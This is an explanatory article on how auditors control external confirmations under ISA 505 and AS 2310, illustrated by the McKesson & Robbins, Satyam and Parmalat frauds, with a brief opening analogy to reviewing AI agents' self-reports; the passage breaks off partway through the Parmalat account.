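# Auditor control of confirmations, electronic confirmation platforms, and the equivalent for AI agent work

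## Audit confirmations and the ways they can be falsified

An audit confirmation is a written answer that an auditor gets directly from someone outside the company being audited, such as a bank about the money in an account, a customer about an unpaid bill, or a warehouse about the goods it stores. Auditors want these answers because managers prepare the company's accounts, and dishonest managers can also prepare the invoices, ledgers and bank statements that seem to support them. Confirmation works only if the question reaches the right party and a truthful answer comes back unaltered. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as code, email or payment services. When the only account of its work comes from the agent itself, a reviewer is in a similar position to an auditor who has only the managers' records.

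### What an auditor checks

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An auditor from an independent firm then examines the records behind them and gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's position. Auditors test samples, mostly to limit cost. The American Institute of Accountants, the profession's national body in the United States, explained why in a 1939 report that opens its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). It wrote that an auditor would have to examine all transactions in detail to take every chance of exposing dishonesty, and that most companies could not justify the cost.

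Each line in the statements contains claims, which auditors call assertions. "Cash at bank, $40 million" contains at least two: that the money exists, and that the company has a right to it (for example, it has not pledged the money to a lender). A line for debts also contains the assertion of completeness, which means that the managers have left no debt out. One answer from a bank may settle whether the money exists without settling the other assertions.

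The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets out the American rules on confirmation in *AS 2310* (2023). Under *AS 2310*, evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. One reason is that the outsider keeps a separate record, so a fraudster has to corrupt a second set of books or a second person. The other is that the evidence comes directly to the auditor. If the finance director hands over a bank statement, they have had the chance to edit it, even if it came from the bank.

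The word "generally" in that rule allows for exceptions. When the PCAOB rewrote its standard, one commenter objected that evidence from a confirming party, the outsider who receives the auditor's question, is not truly independent. The board kept the word "independent" in its rule on evidence, reasoning that auditors understand the idea well enough, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023).

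### Requests and answers

In a positive confirmation request, the auditor asks for a reply whatever the answer is. Usually the auditor states the amount and asks the confirming party to agree or disagree. In a blank form, the auditor leaves the amount out so that the confirming party has to look it up. The ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains in its guide to the international standard that a respondent who is given a figure may agree with it without checking. Blank forms get a lower response rate because they take more effort to answer.

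In a negative request, the auditor asks the confirming party to reply only if it disagrees. The auditor then treats a lack of reply as agreement. This is weak evidence, since someone who threw the letter away would not reply either.

A confirmation response has to be in writing and come directly to the auditor. If it differs from what the company told the auditor, the difference is an exception. Many exceptions are innocent, such as a payment in transit or a clerical slip, but the auditor has to find out whether they are. The PCAOB counts silence as a nonresponse, along with undelivered requests, refusals, replies that do not come directly from the intended party, and purely oral answers. According to the SEC notice, even a video recording of a call with the confirming party would count as a nonresponse, though the auditor could still weigh it as another kind of evidence.

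If the auditor receives no response, or one that cannot be trusted, the auditor performs alternative procedures, which are other tests of the same item. For cash, the auditor might view the account on the bank's secure website. For a customer's unpaid bill, the auditor might look for a later payment or shipping documents. The reliability of these substitutes depends on who produced the documents.

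### McKesson & Robbins

An American textbook recommended confirmation for bank deposits and customers' debts as early as 1912, but auditors treated it as optional for the debts. That changed after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light in December 1938.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings, and its 1940 findings appear in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). The company had reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. About $19 million of that did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money that customers owe) and $75,000 of cash. The president, known as Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. Together they invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, five Canadian suppliers stored the goods, an agent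 called W.W. Smith & Company sold them, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, handled the payments. These firms were fictions or fronts, and one of the brothers ran their offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts.

McKesson's auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., never wrote to the customers. When they raised the idea, the president asked them not to, according to a letter that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent to its members. They also thought it unnecessary because the foreign accounts looked excellent. They had checked invoices and shipping papers and had seen what appeared to be customer payments soon after year-end. An auditor today might use the same kinds of document in alternative procedures, but at McKesson they appear to have been forged.

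Letters to the customers would probably have ended the scheme, because the foreign firms were real and had done no such business with McKesson. The SEC thought confirming receivables and inspecting inventory should have exposed the overstatement.

Price Waterhouse did ask some outsiders for confirmation. It received confirmations of the inventory from the five Canadian suppliers by mail, direct to its own offices, but these appear to have been forgeries too. The auditors were communicating directly with the suppliers, but Coster's circle ran those organisations. The SEC therefore took the view that where a client does business through agents whom the auditor knows only from that client, the auditor has to establish their reliability by completely independent methods.

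Within a year, the American Institute of Accountants changed its rules. From 1939 it treated confirmation of receivables "by direct communication with the debtors" as generally accepted procedure, wherever this was practicable and reasonable and the sums were significant. For goods held by outside custodians, written confirmation was enough unless the goods made up a significant share of the assets, in which case the auditor had to make supplementary inquiries. The rule on goods is more relevant to the forged supplier letters, but the Institute did not specify what the inquiries should be.

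### One bank confirmation from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer reports $40 million in an account at a foreign bank. The auditor first chooses that account for confirmation. The auditor has to make this choice, because managers with one false account would offer the others instead. The auditor then needs an address for the request, preferably that of a named person at the bank who knows about the account, and checks it, for instance against the bank's public listings.

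Management can refuse to let the auditor send a confirmation request. Some reasons for refusing are legitimate, such as a delicate legal dispute, but others are not, so the auditor has to ask why and look for evidence that the reason is valid.

If nobody objects, the auditor sends the request by post or email, without passing it through anyone at the company, and gives the auditor's own return address. Many banks now answer only through an electronic platform, which carries both the request and the reply. Someone at the bank looks up the balance, writes and signs the answer, and sends it directly to the auditor. If the bank sends it to the company by mistake, the auditor asks for it again. If no direct reply arrives, the auditor has a nonresponse, even if the finance director has a convincing copy.

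Finally, the auditor evaluates the reply by comparing the sender's address with the address on the request, looking for a signature and for some sign that the bank was answering this particular request, and checking the amount against the company's books. In practice, the rule that auditors must keep control of the process means carrying out these steps.

### Five points of attack

A fraudster can go after the address, the request on its way out, the reply, the confirming party, or the question itself.

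A false address may be the neatest of these methods, because the auditor often gets the address from the company. The managers supply a mailbox they control, or an email domain one letter away from the bank's. The auditor then sends the request personally, receives the reply directly, and checks that it came from the address on the request. That check is worthless because the address itself is false. Only comparing the address with a source outside the company would help.

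An interceptor leaves the correct address unchanged but gets the request before the bank does. This can be as simple as an employee offering to post the letters. PCAOB inspectors have found company staff involved in sending or receiving confirmations, according to the SEC notice. The interceptor can write the reply or destroy the request. If the request is destroyed, the lack of a response pushes the auditor towards alternative procedures, which may rely on documents supplied by the company.

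Someone can forge a bank's reply or change the figure in a real one. A forged letter purporting to be from Bank of America was at the centre of the collapse of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group. The PCAOB's list of warning signs includes an unexpected return address, a missing signature, and no trace of the original request. These signs can help auditors catch careless forgers, but someone who has seen the request can copy the bank's letterhead, attach the request and sign a plausible name.

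Even when the channel works perfectly, a confirmation can be false because the confirming party lies or doesn't check. A customer may want to keep a favourite supplier happy, a bank employee may take a bribe, and a clerk with forty forms to get through may sign them all. Blank forms make it harder to sign without checking, but they don't stop a liar, who already knows what figure to write. Auditors may also be too optimistic about what confirmations detect. In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors and found that they put the detection rate of receivable confirmations 20 to 40 percentage points above the rates in empirical research.

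Finally, an accurate confirmation can still mislead the auditor if the request left out an important question. For example, a bank may correctly confirm that an account holds $40 million without disclosing that the money secures somebody else's loan, because the auditor asked only about the balance. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider asking banks about credit lines, other debts and guarantees as well as balances, and to consider asking parties to unusual transactions about side agreements.

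### How much a clean reply is worth

A small calculation shows how much turns on the channel. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 5% of accounts like the manufacturer's are fictitious. A real account produces a clean reply, one that matches the company's books and raises no doubts, 95% of the time. The rest are exceptions and nonresponses with innocent causes. A fictitious account produces a clean reply 2% of the time if the auditor controls a direct channel, and 90% of the time if the company controls the channel.

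Bayes' rule gives the chance that an account is fictitious once a clean reply has arrived. Divide the probability of "fictitious and clean" by the total probability of "clean":

- Direct channel: (0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.001 ÷ 0.9035, or about 0.1%.
- Company-controlled channel: (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.9475, or about 4.7%.

If 500 of 10,000 accounts are fictitious, the 9,500 real ones return 9,025 clean replies through either channel. The fictitious accounts return 10 clean replies through the direct channel and 450 through the company's channel. An auditor who receives a signed letter through the company's channel therefore learns almost nothing, because the probability that the account is fictitious falls only from 5% to 4.7%.

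The lack of a clean reply is also weaker evidence of a fictitious account when confirmations go through the company. Through the direct channel, 490 of the fictitious accounts and 475 of the real ones fail to produce a clean reply, so a failure raises the chance that an account is fictitious from 5% to about 51%. Through the company's channel, a failure raises it only to about 9.5%.

The result leans on several assumptions. The 5% starting point is a guess, and in practice the auditor never sees the 2% or the 90%. The 2% is the most fragile number. If the direct channel caught 68% of fictitious accounts instead of 98%, a gap in the middle of Armitage's range, a clean reply would leave the chance of fiction at about 1.7%. (Armitage asked about customers' debts, so the transfer to bank accounts is loose.)

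The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows which channel is in use, but a false address is designed to hide this. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that whoever invented a fictitious account has also captured a channel that looks direct. A fictitious account then gets a clean reply 10.8% of the time (0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 90%), and the chance that an account is fictitious after a clean reply is about 0.6%, more than five times the chance when the channel really is direct.

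The auditor also cannot fix a bad channel by collecting more replies through it. Under Bayes' rule, a second letter counts in full only if it could have gone wrong independently of the first, which is not true of two letters from the same forger. Price Waterhouse had more than 700 crude-drug receivables to examine and many documents supporting them. The SEC considered whether checking every transaction would have caught Coster, and thought it would mostly have given the same people more forged documents to review.

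## What ISA 505 and AS 2310 require of the auditor

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national bodies adopt, sometimes with changes. ISA 505 covers confirmations. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's AS 2310 instead. Both standards put the auditor in charge of the exchange with the confirming party. They differ on whether the auditor has to confirm anything at all, and on how much detail they give about what to do when something goes wrong.

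### ISA 505

New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) adopted the international text, and the paragraph numbers below follow the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011). The standard starts from the generalisations that evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company, when the auditor gets it directly, and when it is in documentary form. A bank statement supplied by the finance director is documentary and arguably comes from an independent source, but the auditor did not get it directly from the bank. Most of ISA 505 is about ensuring that the auditor gets evidence directly.

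Under paragraph 7, the auditor keeps control over confirmation requests by doing four things:

1. Deciding what to confirm. This is usually a balance, but it can also be the terms of a contract, or the absence of a side agreement.
2. Choosing the confirming party, who should know about the item. At a bank, that may mean the official who handles the arrangement in question.
3. Designing the request. This includes making sure that the address is right and that the reply will come straight back to the auditor.
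4. Sending the request, and any follow-up.

The list doesn't include receiving the reply. The auditor controls how the reply comes back only by putting the right return details on the request, and through the definition of a confirmation, which covers only a written response that reaches the auditor directly.

The company can still be involved in a confirmation process that the auditor controls. Some confirming parties will answer only if the request carries management's authorisation, as the XRB notes in its guidance on designing requests. Managers will therefore often know which bank the auditor is about to write to, which gives a dishonest manager some time to prepare.

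The guidance on addresses is one sentence in paragraph A6, under which the auditor tests the validity of some or all of the addresses before sending the requests. It specifies no method or minimum number. This is little guidance, given that a false address defeats every later check that relies on it. An auditor who tests ten of fifty addresses has apparently followed the guidance, but a fraudster may need only one of the forty untested addresses. Under paragraph A7, an auditor who gets no answer may verify the address again before sending a second request.

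If management refuses to let the auditor send a confirmation request, paragraph 8 of ISA 505 requires the auditor to test management's reasons, reconsider the risk of misstatement (including fraud), and perform alternative procedures. If the refusal turns out to be unreasonable, or the alternative procedures don't produce reliable evidence, paragraph 9 requires the auditor to tell the people who oversee management, typically the board of directors, and determine what the refusal means for the audit opinion.

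Under paragraphs 10 and 11, an auditor who doubts a reply's reliability must get further evidence to resolve those doubts. The guidance gives two examples of grounds for doubt: the reply reached the auditor indirectly, or it appeared not to come from the party the auditor wrote to. If the reply proves unreliable, the auditor must also consider what that implies for the rest of the audit, because someone who forged one reply may have forged other evidence.

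According to the XRB text, it is difficult to prove where an emailed or faxed reply came from, to establish that the sender had authority to answer, and to detect alterations. Encryption, digital signatures and checks on a website's authenticity may help. The auditor may also telephone the confirming party to ask whether it sent the email. The call helps only if the auditor finds the number independently, though the guidance doesn't include this condition. If the bank uses another company to coordinate its replies, the auditor may also check whether the answer came from the proper source, whether the respondent had authority to give it, and whether anything interfered with the transmission.

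Under paragraph 13 of ISA 505, if the auditor has decided that a reply to a positive confirmation request is necessary, alternative procedures can't replace it. If no reply comes, the auditor must consider how that affects the audit opinion. A reply may be necessary when the information exists only outside the company, or when there is a particular risk that managers and employees are colluding.

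Under the guidance on missing replies, an unexpectedly low or high number of responses may point to fraud. Some customers will lose or ignore the letters, so if every customer answers promptly, somebody else may be answering for them.

### AS 2310

In the release adopting the current standard, the PCAOB (2023) traces the American requirement to the rule on receivables that followed McKesson & Robbins. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who hadn't confirmed receivables also had to disclose this in their report. The last version from the accountants' own institute took effect in 1992, and the PCAOB took it over in 2003. By then it was already dated, because it had been written for confirmations sent by mail. The PCAOB proposed a replacement in 2010 but never adopted it. It proposed another in December 2022, received 46 comment letters, and adopted the new standard in September 2023.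 According to the PCAOB, the standard applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

Paragraph .14 of AS 2310 says the purpose of control is to "minimize the likelihood" that anyone intercepts or alters what passes between the auditor and the confirming party. Paragraph .15 makes the auditor responsible for selecting the items, sending the requests and receiving the responses. Under paragraph .16, both the request and the response must go directly between the auditor and the confirming party, though an electronic platform may carry them if it passes a separate test.

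The auditor also has to make sure that each request goes to the right address and to someone who knows about the item. Like ISA 505, AS 2310 doesn't prescribe a method for this. The PCAOB mentions that some auditors compare the addresses they get from the company with the street addresses and email domains on the confirming party's website. It left this example out of the standard because it didn't want auditors to think those were the only steps they could take.

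The auditor has to consider who answers as well as where the letter goes. This includes taking into account any information the auditor has about a confirming party's motives or independence, and where that information came from. The PCAOB gives the example of a manager who says that a certain party is unlikely to reply. The manager may be right, or may be hiding how much the company owes that party. The PCAOB also cites its earlier guidance on emerging markets, where it warned that staff at a small firm with only one large customer may agree to falsify a document if that customer asks.

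Paragraph .18 of AS 2310 lists signs that a confirmation may have been intercepted, such as a reply from an unexpected address. None of these signs proves interception. For example, an auditor might write to a named bank clerk, get a reply from a different mailbox at the bank, and then find out that the bank answers all such requests from one central mailbox. That would resolve the doubt. If the auditor can't determine that the response is reliable, .19 requires alternative procedures. Under PCAOB standards, auditors aren't expected to be experts in authenticating documents, so the rule depends on them following up on the signs they do notice.

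Under paragraph .22 of AS 2310, a reply sent to anyone other than the auditor counts as a nonresponse unless the confirming party resends it directly to the auditor.

When a reliable answer disagrees with the company's figure, the auditor generally has to look at outside documents before accepting an innocent explanation. In an example from the PCAOB, the company's books show an unpaid invoice for $20,000, but the customer says it owes $18,000. The customer had overpaid another invoice by $2,000 and deducted that amount from this one, while the company had recorded the overpayment elsewhere. The auditor confirms that nothing is misstated by checking the customer's purchase orders and payments as well as the company's invoices. The auditor still has to ask whether the mix-up points to a weakness in the company's controls.

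AS 2310 goes furthest beyond ISA 505 in paragraph .24. If receivables or cash held by third parties are a significant account, the auditor should confirm them or get the evidence by directly accessing the outside party's own records. An account is significant if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains an error large enough to matter. The auditor doesn't have to confirm every bank account, but has to choose among them with some understanding of how the company manages its money. Sensible choices include accounts opened or closed during the year and accounts with many transactions.

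Under paragraph .25 of AS 2310, an auditor whose experience shows that customers won't answer can, instead of confirming receivables, use outside information that the company has already received, such as later payments, carriers' shipping documents and signed contracts. The auditor has to document the decision. The company's own journal entries aren't enough by themselves, even if the auditor's software matches them against each other. Paragraph .25 doesn't extend to cash, which a bank can normally confirm.

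The auditor has to perform the alternative procedures described in Appendix C and consider whether the failure to get a confirmation changes the assessment of fraud risk. The alternative procedures are not required for items too small to matter. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor samples 50 invoices, receives satisfactory replies for 45, and tests two of the other five by other means. The auditor may leave the last three untested if treating them as completely wrong, and projecting that error onto all the invoices from which the sample came, would not change the conclusion.

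### "Shall" and "should"

Requirements use "shall" in ISA 505 and "should" in AS 2310. The difference in meaning is small here, although "should" sounds weaker in everyday English.

The IAASB defines "shall" in ISA 200, its standard on the general conduct of an audit, to mean that the auditor has to comply with a requirement whenever it is relevant. In exceptional circumstances the auditor may depart from a requirement, but then has to achieve its aim by other procedures. The PCAOB's Rule 3101 gives "should" almost the same meaning. The auditor has to comply unless they can demonstrate that other steps achieved the objective. The PCAOB reserves "must" and "shall" for duties with no exceptions, so an American reader could easily think the international standards are stricter than they are.

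"Should consider" is weaker than "should". The auditor must think about the step, and the PCAOB expects a record of that thinking, but the auditor may then decide against it. The PCAOB uses this wording for asking a bank about loans and guarantees, and for confirming the terms of unusual transactions. For unusual transactions, one investor group wanted "should" and other commenters wanted "may consider", but the PCAOB kept "should consider".

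| | ISA 505 | AS 2310 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding word | "Shall": comply, or in exceptional cases achieve the aim another way | "Should": comply, or show that other steps achieved the objective |
| Duty to confirm | None here; a separate standard, ISA 330, makes the auditor consider it | Cash and receivables when significant, with direct access as an equal option |
| Control | Decide, choose, design and address, send | Select, send, receive |
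| Addresses | Must be right; guidance to test some or all before sending | Must be right; no method given |
| Doubtful reply | Get further evidence; if the reply is unreliable, reassess fraud risk | If reliability remains in doubt, perform alternative procedures |
| Reply sent to the company | The auditor may ask for it again | The auditor should ask for it again, or treat it as a nonresponse |
| Management refuses | Paragraphs 8 and 9 | Left to other PCAOB standards |
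| Negative requests as the only test | Allowed if risk is low and three other conditions hold | Not sufficient |
| Direct access | Not mentioned in the definition of a confirmation | Accepted in place of confirmation |

The second row probably matters most in practice. An auditor who never sends a request breaks none of ISA 505's rules about requests, but still needs enough evidence from other sources. The row on management's refusal makes the two standards look more different than they are. The PCAOB left refusals out of AS 2310 to avoid repeating its other standards, which already cover unreasonable restrictions on the audit.

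### Direct access and whose login the auditor uses

Many banks can show an auditor a balance on a website or send it to the auditor's computers through a software interface, so the auditor no longer has to ask the bank for it.

To check the manufacturer's $40 million in a foreign account, the auditor could use a read-only login issued by the bank, use the company's own login, or watch someone in the finance department log in. All three could show the same balance, but the PCAOB treats only the first as equivalent to confirmation. It reasons that this evidence is at least as persuasive as a confirmation reply because the auditor sees the outside party's records first-hand. The PCAOB's release describes the other two as alternative procedures for when confirmation has failed. An auditor who goes straight to the company's login, without trying anything else, hasn't satisfied paragraph .24 of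 AS 2310.

It matters who supplies the login, because that party controls which records the auditor can see. If the bank issues it, the bank has dealt with the auditor directly and decided which records to show. A company that supplies the login may also have supplied the web address, and it can choose a login that leaves out some accounts. The PCAOB suggests that the auditor first determine that the website is valid, which serves the same purpose as checking the address on a confirmation request.

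Even when a login comes from the right source, the auditor has to consider whether that outside party has any incentive to provide access to misleading information, just as the auditor would when choosing someone to answer a confirmation letter.

The American and British regulators classify direct access differently. The PCAOB doesn't count it as confirmation, because a confirmation response is a written communication in answer to a request. One commenter asked the PCAOB to follow the American Institute of CPAs, which writes the rules for other American audits. The Institute accepts direct access as confirmation where, for example, the confirming party provides the access codes. The PCAOB declined, but the classification makes little difference for cash and receivables, because either confirmation or direct access satisfies paragraph .24.

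In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) extends "electronic medium" in the definition to cover information that auditors access directly through "web portals, software interfaces or other digital means". It takes effect for periods commencing on or after 15 December 2024. The FRC published two versions under that heading, and only one is labelled "proposed" in its body, but both have the same wording on direct access.

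The British definition doesn't specify whose login the auditor uses, which seems a real gap. If watching the finance director log in counts as direct access, it would also count as a confirmation, and the company would again be between the auditor and the bank. The FRC may not intend this. It lists a review of online banking among the alternative procedures for a bank that hasn't replied, which suggests that it sees some online viewing as second best. But the text doesn't specify which online viewing counts as direct access. The same list includes visiting the bank with management to get a confirmation in person, which is odd in a standard about keeping control away from management.

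The FRC adds a warning that AS 2310 lacks. A software interface may provide evidence that a figure is accurate, but not that the list of accounts and debts is complete. Suppose the interface returns the balance of whatever account number the auditor enters. It will report the $40 million correctly, but if the manufacturer also has a loan from the same bank, under a number that nobody gave the auditor, the interface won't show it. A letter asking the bank to list everything it holds for the company and everything the company owes might reveal the loan. Under AS 2310, the auditor should consider sending the bank a request about loans and guarantees even after viewing the cash balance directly, which partly addresses the problem.

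The revised British text also prohibits negative requests altogether, so British auditors can no longer treat silence as agreement.

### What commenters disputed

The PCAOB's 2022 proposal for AS 2310 would have required auditors to confirm cash, with no exception. Accounting firms objected that they could sometimes see the bank's records for themselves, and that this was better evidence than a letter. Some commenters wanted to drop the requirement and let auditors choose the most effective test. The PCAOB kept the requirement but added direct access to the bank's records as a second way of meeting it. This looks like a good compromise, since the auditor's direct contact with those records protects investors, and a login from the bank provides that contact.

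The PCAOB's proposal would have let an auditor skip confirming receivables if other tests would produce evidence "at least as persuasive". Investor groups thought this gave auditors too much freedom and wanted them to show that the other evidence was better, while firms thought it gave auditors too little. Several firms said that "persuasive" was undefined, and one commenter predicted that auditors would send confirmations just to avoid second-guessing by inspectors. The PCAOB replaced the comparison with a test of whether the auditor can feasibly obtain direct evidence.

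The practical problem behind this was that auditors often get no reply. Patients and utility customers often ignore their letters, and large retailers and defence contractors may refuse to answer as policy. Several commenters pointed out that no law obliges most of them to reply. Banks and other companies also now warn their customers against answering unexpected messages about their accounts, because of phishing. One commenter worried that criminals would send fake blank forms to collect people's bank details. The auditor and an honest recipient therefore each have to wonder whether the other's message is genuine.

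The strongest reaction seems to have come from internal auditors, the employees who check a company's controls. The proposal barred external auditors from using them to select items, send requests or receive responses, on the ground that this would create a risk of interception. Many commenters took this as a slur on internal auditors' competence and objectivity. The PCAOB replied that it had not meant this, and rewrote the ban as a list of what the external auditor must do. Internal auditors still cannot do those three jobs, but they can help with other parts of the work.

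This rule seems right, even if most internal auditors are honest. At McKesson, the president and his brothers were running the fraud. An internal auditor who works for such a president may have to choose between altering a letter and losing their job. The external auditor usually can't tell which companies are like that, so the rule has to cover all of them.

Firms had more success with a complaint about tone. Some said that the proposal always treated confirmation as the best evidence, and that it would encourage people to expect too much of it in cases of fraud. The PCAOB denied creating unrealistic expectations, but it dropped a paragraph describing confirmation as generally more persuasive than other procedures where there is a risk of fraud. It also changed another paragraph to emphasize the source of the evidence instead of the type of test. Finally, it softened the proposal's call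 for a second request when a reply is missing. Under the final text, an automated reminder may be enough.

### When auditors let the client handle confirmations

The PCAOB cites its enforcement orders against Price Waterhouse, Bangalore (2011) and the American firm Marcum (2020) as examples of auditors who failed to keep control.

The Bangalore case arose from Satyam Computer Services, an Indian outsourcing company. In January 2009 its chairman confessed that about $1 billion of cash on its balance sheet didn't exist. The SEC brought a parallel case against the Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers. It found that their staff had routinely left the delivery and collection of cash confirmations entirely to clients, and had rarely if ever checked the answers with the banks. The confirmations in the file may have looked like outside evidence, but they had passed through the hands of the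 company being audited.

The PCAOB lists the same order under two further failings. The auditors did not respond adequately to contradictory evidence from the confirmation process, and their work on receivables was deficient. The Marcum order also appears under contradictory evidence. It is hard to know how far to generalise from two cases, but auditors who are careless about who sends the confirmation requests may also be careless in reading the responses.

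The auditor must evaluate the responses properly as well as keep the letters out of the client's hands. In 2020 the SEC brought a case against Mancera, the auditor of a Mexican homebuilder that had committed a multibillion-dollar fraud. According to the PCAOB, the auditors requested information on cash balances and received responses, but failed to evaluate them properly.

All of these audits took place under older standards, and the old American standard already required auditors to keep control of confirmations. One commenter argued that inspectors' findings mostly come from auditors who don't follow the rules, so new rules wouldn't reduce them much. The PCAOB replied that it was also responding to changes in practice and to frauds that auditors had missed, and that clearer duties should help. The commenter has a point about control of the channel, where the new standard mostly restates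 the old duty in plainer words. The PCAOB's reply is more convincing on cash, because the old standard didn't address confirming it. The PCAOB's staff found that some large firms' manuals already required auditors to confirm cash, while others only suggested it, and some manuals used by smaller firms didn't discuss it. The PCAOB expected the overall effect of the new standard to be "relatively modest".

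### Whether recipients notice a wrong balance

The rules described so far protect requests and responses as they pass between the auditor and the confirming party, but they don't make the confirming party read the request. The XRB text and the American release both acknowledge that someone may agree with a stated figure without checking it.

Researchers can test this by sending real customers a deliberately wrong balance and counting how many object. Because the researchers know the correct balance and nobody has tampered with the mail, the test isolates how carefully recipients check. The direction of the error may matter too, since customers have much more reason to object to a balance that is too high than to one that is too low.

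The PCAOB cites a 2008 review of confirmation research by Caster, Elder and Janvrin, which found that practitioners often regard confirmations as among the most persuasive forms of evidence and that response rates appear to be falling. It describes the research on the confirmation process as limited, although nearly every audit uses confirmations.

A low detection rate compounds with sampling, because the auditor hears of an error only if a customer with a wrong balance is in the sample and objects. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a company's customer balances are too high, and that the auditor writes to 60 customers chosen at random, all of whom reply. If each customer with a wrong balance objects with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that the auditor hears at least one objection is 1 − (1 − 0.05*d*)^60.

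- If every such customer objects, the chance is about 95%.
- If half of them object, it is about 78%.
- If 30% of them object, it is about 60%.

An auditor who planned the sample assuming that customers always notice would put the chance of missing the problem at 5%, when it might be 40%. Restoring a 95% chance of finding it would take about 122 letters if half the customers object, and about 204 if only 30% do.

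Blank forms address the cause more directly, because the customer has to fill in the balance instead of agreeing to one already stated. Fewer customers return them, but the auditor records each missing reply as a nonresponse and performs alternative procedures. A careless "agreed" on a form that states the balance is harder to notice because it is filed as a clean confirmation.

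## Parmalat: a forged letter from Bank of America

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. A forged confirmation letter in Bank of America's name had supported €3.95 billion of cash (about $4.9 billion) that didn't exist. The bank may never have received a request from the auditor. Several Parmalat executives testified that partners at the audit firm had helped with the fraud. If they were right, better control of the letters would have changed nothing, because the partners already knew that the money wasn't there. The case therefore gives only limited support to the lesson people often draw from it, that auditors shouldn't let the client handle the post.

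### What Bonlat was for

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat in 1961 and built the business on long-life milk. By 2003 it employed about 36,000 people, and his family still owned 51% of the shares. According to Storelli's account in *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005), which draws on the managers' testimony, the company was losing money in South America while Tanzi took cash out of it for his family's tourism business and football club. Parmalat could cover the gap only by borrowing, and lenders might have stopped lending if they had seen the losses.

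Fausto Tonna, the chief financial officer, hid the losses in offshore companies that Parmalat owned. The most important was Bonlat Financing Corporation, which Parmalat set up in the Cayman Islands in 1998 or 1999 (the sources disagree). According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* (2004), Bonlat started with about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets from two older companies of the same kind, and its worthless assets grew to about $7 billion by the end of 2002 and €8.6 billion by September 2003. Tonna admitted that none of Bonlat's assets was real.

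A simplified example shows why such a company ends up needing a bank account. Suppose a subsidiary in Brazil has €100 million of bills that its customers will never pay. Instead of recording a loss, as it should, it sells the bills to Bonlat at full price and records €100 million that Bonlat now owes it, so its own books show no loss. But in the accounts Parmalat publishes for the whole group, debts between group companies cancel out, so Bonlat has to show something worth €100 million. Cash in a bank account is a better choice than the unpaid bills, because the bills get older every quarter and an auditor will eventually ask why nobody has paid them.

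Parmalat's managers therefore invented trades for Bonlat, and then the money the trades had supposedly earned. The best-known was a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. The investors who later sued pointed out that a real Parmalat subsidiary in Chile had a contract with the same importer for 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year, as the American judge Lewis Kaplan recounts in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009). The invented sale was about forty times that annual amount.

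Bonlat needed somewhere to keep the proceeds. According to Storelli, Tonna testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random. The choice was odd because the bank also underwrote Parmalat's bonds, so its staff might have noticed that the deposits were missing. By the end of 2002, the account supposedly held €3.95 billion of cash and securities in New York, equal to about 94% of the €4.2 billion of cash that Parmalat's accounts showed for the whole group in the third quarter of 2003.

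The imaginary cash also made Parmalat's debts look manageable, because readers of the accounts could subtract the cash from the debts. In 2003 the managers falsely told American investors that they had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of the company's bonds, when the company still owed that money.

*Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) quotes a Merrill Lynch analyst who asked in December 2002 why Parmalat kept borrowing when it had so much cash. The analyst estimated that Parmalat was paying more on its debt than it earned on its deposits, and told clients to sell. American investors had put a similar question to the company in 2001. Parmalat replied that it had several reasons for holding large amounts of cash and "has never squandered them". An auditor, unlike these investors, could ask the bank about the cash.

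### The request and the reply

Italian law required companies to change auditors every nine years, so in 1999 Deloitte took over Parmalat's group audit from the Italian member of Grant Thornton, an international network of accounting firms. But Parmalat kept Grant Thornton as the auditor of Bonlat and other offshore companies. Deloitte still had to give an opinion on the whole group's financial statements, and it relied on Grant Thornton's work for the offshore companies. As a result, Deloitte didn't itself audit the bank account in which Parmalat reported holding nearly all its cash.

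The forged confirmation was dated 6 March 2003 and stated that Bonlat held cash and securities. Grant Thornton reportedly said it had requested the confirmation in December 2002, which would be a natural time to prepare for a year-end audit. The request date is hard to verify. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* mentions only that Grant Thornton obtained the document during its audit of Bonlat. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, which announced the American case in December 2003, states that Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation but does not describe a request.

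There are three versions of what happened to the request:

- Grant Thornton put it in Parmalat's internal mail. This comes from *Parma splat*, an article in The Economist from January 2004, which qualifies the claim with "it seems".
- Grant Thornton sent it through Parmalat's finance chief. The source appears to be a student paper that someone reposted online, so this version is unverified.
- Grant Thornton may not have sent a request at all. The first American investors to sue alleged that the firm failed "on at least eight occasions" to send confirmation requests in its audits of Parmalat subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*. It is unclear whether the letter to Bank of America was one of the eight.

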